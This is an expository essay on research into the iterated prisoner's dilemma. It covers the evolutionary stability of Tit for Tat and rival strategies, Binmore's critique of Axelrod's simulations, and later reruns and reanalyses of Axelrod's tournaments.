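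A strategy that passes these tests may still not last. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations from a population of constant defectors, with a 0.1 per cent error rate and new strategies arriving at random. Contrite Tit for Tat or close variants of it prevailed in 79 runs when T was 5.5 and in 71 when T was 3.5. Another 20 runs at the lower value ended with Pavlov or its variants. Constant defection and Grim count as stable at both values, but they did not persist, because new strategies arrived in small groups and the little their members earned from one another was enough for them to invade. The design favoured Contrite Tit for Tat in one respect, because players always knew each other's standing.

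### Strategies that choose at random

Brembs reports that Lorberbaum extended the instability proof in 1994 to strategies that use chance. Lorberbaum and colleagues (2002) later suggested, in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, that the result might be "a mathematical technicality". The proof allows players whose chance of cooperating is arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and no real animal or person is that reliable.

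They therefore required the probability of cooperating to stay between e and 1 − e after every history, for a small number e. They proved that a stable strategy must always cooperate with probability e or 1 − e. Among strategies that look back one round, only the nearly pure versions of Pavlov, Grim and constant defection are stable when e is small enough. Pavlov's stability must depend on the payoffs, since with Axelrod's payoffs and w below 1 it is not a best response to itself.

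Tit for Tat is not on the list. Generous Tit for Tat cannot be on it, because it forgives a third of defections, a probability between the extremes. The list does not settle whether Contrite Tit for Tat is stable. That strategy looks back more than one round, because a player's standing depends on earlier moves.

The 2002 result shows that some strategies can be evolutionarily stable, but Tit for Tat is not one of them. Two of the three stable strategies cooperate very little. Constant defectors hardly ever cooperate, and two Grim players stop cooperating after the first mistake and rarely start again.

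### How large a share cooperation needs

Piotr Swistak and Jonathan Bendor, who was one of the researchers behind the 1991 noisy tournament, approached the dispute by separating a strategy's ability to survive an invasion from its ability to eliminate the invaders. In Kuhn's notation, their condition for survival is the same as Maynard Smith's except that when V(i,i) = V(j,i), it requires only V(i,j) ≥ V(j,j). A strategy that meets this condition survives a small invasion, even by several strategies at once, if strategies grow in proportion to their scores.

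Tit for Tat meets this condition when w is above 2/3. A newcomer can match the residents' score against Tit for Tat only by cooperating with it in every round. At w = 0.9, Tit for Tat then also earns 30 points against the newcomer. Newcomers cannot average more than 30 points among themselves, because two players with the same strategy can do no better than cooperate in every round.

This is compatible with Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, in which new suspicious players had to keep arriving. If each new strategy instead enters only once, at 1 per cent of the population, the suspicious players disappear so quickly that Tit for Two Tats grows only from 1 per cent to about 1.02 per cent. Boyd and Lorberbaum's stricter condition would protect a strategy under any rule that makes higher-scoring strategies grow, but no strategy can meet it when w is high.

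Kuhn notes, however, that survival in this weaker sense is possible at every level of cooperation, from none to complete. Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, therefore compared how large a share of the population different strategies need to hold their position. They found that part of Axelrod's evolutionary story is false but that his main intuition is right in one specific sense. Strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share. Less efficient strategies need more, and constant defection is the least robust.

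In a very long match, Tit for Tat and its opponent average practically the same score per round, x, because Tit for Tat finishes at most 5 points behind. If Tit for Tat players make up a share p of the population and a single kind of newcomer makes up the rest, Tit for Tat players average pR + (1 − p)x, where R is the reward for mutual cooperation. The newcomers average at most px + (1 − p)R, even if they cooperate perfectly among themselves. Since x cannot exceed R, Tit for Tat does at least as well as any such newcomer once it has more than half the population.

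Constant defectors lack this protection because even a tiny group of Tit for Tat players can spread among them when matches are long. They can keep such a group out only if they make up nearly the whole population. This strengthens Axelrod's observation that cooperators can invade in small groups, but it supports a whole family of retaliatory strategies, not just Tit for Tat.

Axelrod's later wording fits this narrower conclusion. In his 2000 essay, he stated his theorem only as the claim that a player facing Tit for Tat "can do no better than" to use it too. He cited Bendor and Swistak's paper and a 1988 review he wrote with Douglas Dion for theorems on how cooperation starts and is sustained.

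### How cooperation can still slip back

Axelrod compared cooperation to a ratchet, but García and van Veelen describe how it can be reversed by an "indirect invasion", in which a newcomer that only ties with the existing strategy makes it possible for another strategy to invade. For example, unconditional cooperators may become common among Tit for Tat players by chance, which lets defectors invade. With w = 0.9 and Axelrod's payoffs, a defector earns 14 points from a Tit for Tat player and 50 from an unconditional cooperator, so defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed about 44 per cent of the population.

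Defection can break down in the same way. Suspicious Tit for Tat behaves exactly like a defector among defectors, so it too can spread by chance. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then plays Tit for Tat can establish lasting cooperation with it. That strategy earns 27 points from a suspicious player and 8.1 from a defector, while everyone else earns 10, so it can invade once suspicious players make up about a tenth of the population.

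García and van Veelen proved in 2016 that, when w is high enough, a route of this kind leads out of every equilibrium of the repeated game, including every collectively stable strategy. In their simulations, these routes produced repeated cycles in which the average payoff rose as cooperation spread and fell as it collapsed. The simulations used populations of 512 and 1,024 players, with w = 0.75 and T = 4, and set no limit on how complicated strategies could become through mutation.

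Because these populations were finite, a strategy that earned the same payoff as the prevailing one could reach a large share by chance, though this usually takes longer in larger populations. The players also carried out every move correctly. Mistakes would block the route through unconditional cooperators in a contrite population, where selection removes those cooperators, but would speed it up among ordinary Tit for Tat players. García and van Veelen argue that the amount of cooperation over time depends more on which new strategies mutation tends to produce than on how sophisticated the players are.

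## Binmore's critique, and how far the tournament results depend on their design

Ken Binmore, a game theorist at University College London, objected to Axelrod's method as well as his conclusions. He did so in his book *Playing Fair* (1994) and again in *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1998), a review of Axelrod's second book, which has the same title. Binmore agreed that repetition can sustain cooperation, but argued that game theorists had proved this decades earlier and that a few simulation runs could not show which of the many possible outcomes evolution would favour.

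### What the folk theorem had already shown

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone. The folk theorem, which by Binmore's account several authors proved in the early 1950s, describes every outcome that an equilibrium can sustain when a game is repeated indefinitely. With Axelrod's payoffs and a high enough w, an equilibrium can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player an average of more than 1 point a round. If either player departs from the pattern, the other defects forever, which leaves the offender with at most 1 point a round from then on.

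Some of these patterns are unfair. Suppose that A defects in every fourth round and otherwise cooperates, while B always cooperates. A averages 3.5 points a round and B 2.25. B's best time to break the pattern is the round before A's next defection. With w = 0.9, defecting then would earn B 14 points over the rest of the match, while continuing to cooperate would earn about 22.

Steady cooperation is therefore one of countless equilibria. Binmore thought Axelrod's real contribution was to ask which of them evolution would select. He credited Axelrod with pioneering what became game theory's standard approach to that question, but rejected his answer.

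### A last round that nobody exploited

Axelrod's ecological simulation used scores from the second tournament, where the matches had fixed lengths, so strictly speaking it simulated a finite game. In such a game, every equilibrium leads to defection in every round. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributed the success of cooperation to the limited set of strategies, which had changed the equilibria.

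The entrants did not know the match lengths. An entrant who knew that no match would go beyond round 308 could have submitted a program that played Tit for Tat until that round and then defected. The program would have gained 2 points against every opponent that was still cooperating, with no risk of punishment.

Nachbar ran new simulations that kept the equilibria of the finite game. They included games of two and six rounds, according to *Twenty Years on*, Hoffmann's (2000) review of the research that followed Axelrod's. Defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, although partial cooperation could thrive for long periods first.

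Binmore agreed that Axelrod had accidentally simulated a finite game, but did not think this necessarily invalidated the results, because none of the 63 strategies exploited the ending. Bruce Linster had also rerun the simulation with an infinitely repeated game and got results close to Axelrod's.

### How much of the population Tit for Tat won

Linster's simulation ended with a mixture of strategies. Tit for Tat was the most common, with just over one sixth of the population. This fits Axelrod's chart of the first 1,000 generations, whose scale stops at 14 per cent. Axelrod also wrote in his 1984 book that "virtually everyone" might eventually use Tit for Tat, and that in the simulation it "gradually displaces all other strategies", but his chart does not support the second statement.

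Tit for Tat could not have taken over completely, because nice strategies all earn 3 points a round from one another. Once only nice strategies remain, each scores the population average and the shares stop changing. Tit for Tat built its final lead while strategies that were not nice were still around.

One sixth is still about ten times Tit for Tat's starting share of 1 in 63. Hoffmann puts reciprocating strategies together at about 75 per cent of the population after 1,000 generations, so the simulation favoured reciprocity much more clearly than it favoured Tit for Tat.

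### Where the simulation starts

Axelrod gave all 63 strategies equal shares at the start. Other starting mixtures can lead to different final states, and the set of mixtures that lead to a particular final state is called its basin of attraction. Linster explored the whole range of starting mixtures and found that Tit for Tat ended up the most common strategy only about a quarter of the time.

Binmore contrasts this with Axelrod's report that Tit for Tat came first under five of six alternative conditions. The comparison is not quite fair, because Axelrod describes those six tests as reweighted tournaments, not evolutionary runs. A quarter is a large share for one strategy among 63, and Binmore does not say whether any other strategy led more often.

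Changing the list of strategies made a bigger difference. Linster also started with all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Always cooperating and always defecting need one state, while Tit for Tat, Grim and Pavlov need two. From many different starting mixtures, Grim ended with more than half the population, although it never forgives a defection.

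Axelrod answered this result in a footnote to his 2000 essay. He wrote that Grim can exploit players who keep trying to cooperate however often it punishes them, and that Linster's set of simple machines contained strategies of this kind. In the second tournament, where many programs tested their opponents with an occasional defection, Grim came 52nd and had the worst result of the 39 nice entries. This is a good reason not to use Grim against unknown opponents. It also supports Binmore's point that the winner depends on which strategies are present at the start.

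### Strategies that open by defecting

Axelrod had found successful strategies that were not nice. *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod 1987) used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new strategies by recombining and mutating successful ones. Each strategy specified a move for every possible history of the last three rounds. Populations of 20 evolved for 50 generations against eight programs that represented the field of the second tournament.

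In most of the 40 runs, the strategies came to resemble Tit for Tat. In 11 runs, however, the median strategy did substantially better than Tit for Tat. These strategies always defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, then used the replies to work out which opponents they could exploit. Axelrod expected them to lose this advantage in a changing population, because the players they exploited would become rarer.

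Binmore replied that this reasoning works for constant defectors but not for every strategy that opens with a defection. His example was Tat-for-Tit, which follows Pavlov's rule but starts by defecting. It keeps defecting against anyone who keeps cooperating, but two Tat-for-Tit players cooperate from the second round on. In a very long match without mistakes, the player in each row averages the following points per round:

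| | Against Tit for Tat | Against Tat-for-Tit | Against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Tat-for-Tit** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Constant cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the three strategies start with equal shares, Tat-for-Tit takes over the whole population. It survives the loss of the constant cooperators because by then it is in the majority and does well against itself. But if the population starts with 70 per cent Tit for Tat, 20 per cent constant cooperators and 10 per cent Tat-for-Tit, then Tat-for-Tit dies out, so the two starting mixtures lie in different basins of attraction.

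Binmore made the same objection to Wu and Axelrod's test, in which Pavlov died out. He argued that a final state that included Pavlov could still have a basin of attraction, but that adding Pavlov and three other strategies to the original 63 was not enough to move the population into it. This is right as a point about evolution, but it is a weaker objection to their finding that Pavlov copes badly with the kinds of program people had submitted.

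As further evidence, Binmore cited simulations that D. Probst had begun for a master's thesis in Basel. Probst ran a very large number of simulations for very long periods, with no binding limit on the complexity of strategies. Strategies like Tit for Tat did well at first, but strategies that open by defecting prevailed in the long run. The typical winner resembled Tat-for-Tit, which cooperates with its own kind, so the results count against the advice never to defect first, but not against cooperation.

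Other long simulations have ended differently. García and van Veelen's produced repeated cycles instead of a lasting winner.

Binmore accepted only retaliation among the four properties that Axelrod praised in Tit for Tat. Grim succeeds without forgiving, and Probst's winners were not nice. He argued that clarity matters only to the extent that a new strategy must be able to recognise copies of itself. Retaliation also need not come from the victim. Binmore described a society of three in which two people play while the third watches, and anyone who defects can expect punishment from whoever plays them next.

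### Simulation and theory

Binmore also complained, more broadly, that Axelrod ran simulations without first checking what theory could show. If a simulation of this kind settles down, it settles on an equilibrium, and theorists can often calculate the equilibria directly. Small disturbances can also change where a simulation ends up or slow it down enormously.

Binmore had run into this problem with John Gale and Larry Samuelson when they studied the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They ran half a million simulations and found that calculating to ten decimal places was not accurate enough. Binmore concluded that Axelrod's simulations could suggest ideas worth testing but had "only rhetorical value" as evidence.

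Axelrod does not appear to have replied to Binmore directly. In his 2000 essay, which does not mention the critique, he ranked simulation below proof but argued that existing mathematics often cannot handle large numbers of players who adapt to one another. In such cases, a simulation can at least prove that a result is possible. He cited Thomas Schelling's housing model, in which highly segregated neighbourhoods form even though families move only if more than a third of their neighbours are of a different type.

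By this standard, the tournaments show that simple reciprocity can beat a varied field of programs that people designed to win. They do not show how often it would, which is what Binmore wanted to know. Hoffmann's review partly answers that question. Cooperation evolved in simulations with many different designs, but often through conditional strategies other than Tit for Tat, and in some defection evolved instead.

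### Scoring the first tournament differently

The tournaments themselves also depended on choices about format and scoring. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the published scores of the first tournament to see what would have happened under other rules. (Amnon Rapoport, the lead author, is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.)

They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. They did this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1 per cent of cases, but won only 11.0 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0 per cent, and the program that had originally come sixth won 24.8 per cent.

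The difference in scores was small. The two programs that did best in the new format beat Tit for Tat by 600 points to 595, which is what happens if a program cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects in the last two. In a final against Tit for Tat and a third program that cooperated to the end, either would finish with 1,796 points to Tit for Tat's 1,795, counting each program's match against itself. The result therefore depends on everyone knowing that the match ends at round 200, and Axelrod had changed his second tournament so that entrants did not know when a match would end. Nice programs still won 99.7 per cent of the two-stage tournaments.

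Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of matches they won. Tit for Tat came last with no wins, while the program with the most, 12, had come eleventh on points. They argued that sports usually rank competitors by wins, and that Axelrod never justified using total points instead.

Counting wins does not suit this game, however. A player who always defects can never lose a match, because the opponent never gets the chance to defect alone. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) write in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that winning against everyone is trivial, so playing well has to mean earning many points. Points in the Prisoner's Dilemma are the payoffs themselves, unlike goals in football, which matter because they help to beat the other team. Players who care only about the difference between their scores are in a zero-sum contest and have no reason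 to cooperate.

Two of their other criticisms hold up better. A program's success in a tournament depends partly on matches between other players. Axelrod himself called two programs, Downing and Graaskamp, kingmakers because they largely determined how the nice programs ranked. Such a ranking is of no use to a person dealing with a single partner.

Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners. They suggested that Tit for Tat might not win if mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, mutual defection lost each player 1, and a lone defector gained 200 while the victim lost 200. Axelrod's stability theorem would still hold, since it would require w to be at least 0.990 and the second tournament used 0.99654, but stability among Tit for Tat players does not guarantee victory in a mixed field.

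Entry rules can matter just as much. In a 2004 anniversary tournament that allowed multiple entries, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that recognised one another and colluded to raise one member's score. The team took the top three places (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*).

### Rerunning the second tournament

Axelrod ran his second tournament once, and because some of the programs made random choices, the result depended partly on chance. Knight and colleagues reran it 25,000 times using the original code. Tit for Tat won 63 per cent of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which originally came third, won 31 per cent. Seven other programs won the rest.

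Borufsen's program is a version of Tit for Tat with added ways of escaping from mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it checks whether the opponent seems to be moving at random or defecting too much, and if so it switches to defection.

The original runner-up, by Danny Champion, fell to twelfth place. Its surviving code contained a bug that could carry over a count of the opponent's cooperative moves from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the bug for their reruns, but it is unclear whether the bug affected the 1980 result.

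They then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received up to four more entries, drawn from 209 strategies in a modern software library. They tested all of the nearly 79 million combinations, using scores averaged over 250 repetitions to reduce the effect of luck.

| Extra entrants | Tit for Tat wins | Borufsen's program wins |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85% | 15% |
| Two | 72% | 27% |
| Three | 61% | 37% |
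| Four | 75% | 22% |

The newcomers themselves won less than 2 per cent of these tournaments, even when four of them entered. So Tit for Tat is hard to beat as long as most of its opponents come from the original field. That field suited it well, since programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves on average. After Tit for Tat's first victory, many entrants had designed programs to cooperate with it.

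Noise changed the rankings considerably. When each move had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, Borufsen's program came tenth and Tit for Tat finished below it. The winner cooperated in 61 per cent of moves, slightly less than the average of 65 per cent, while Tit for Tat cooperated in 70 per cent. Knight and colleagues warn that this test is not entirely fair, because many entrants would have planned for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them. The effect of noise also depends on which programs compete. Hoffmann notes that when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance of misreading a move, Tit for Tat still won.

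### Larger fields

When Knight and colleagues combined the original entries with the whole library, making 272 strategies, the highest-placed original was Borufsen's program, which came 16th. Most of the leaders were strategies that researchers had trained by computer. These strategies cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents. Glynatsi and Knight point out that they had been trained against the same library, so their success there was to be expected.

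Glynatsi and Knight ran more than 11,000 tournaments without noise, drawing random sets of 3 to 195 strategies to avoid relying on any single field. Matches lasted from 1 to 200 rounds. In the median tournament, about a third of the field finished ahead of Tit for Tat. Some matches were too short for reciprocity to be worthwhile, which may have lowered its ranking.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), a later version of this work, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper concluded that no known strategy does well in every kind of tournament. They identified five traits of successful strategies, which only partly match Axelrod's advice. Being nice helps in long matches or when there is no noise. Players should reciprocate both cooperation and defection, but retaliate more readily in short matches and be more generous when mistakes are common. They should also adapt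 to how cooperative the field is. The other two traits contradict Axelrod's advice, since it is acceptable to be clever and it helps to be a little envious.

The disagreement about envy is partly about what the word means. In his 2000 essay, Axelrod accepted that Tit for Tat shows moderate envy, in the sense that it retaliates before the other player can get far ahead, but he still advised against trying to outscore the other player.
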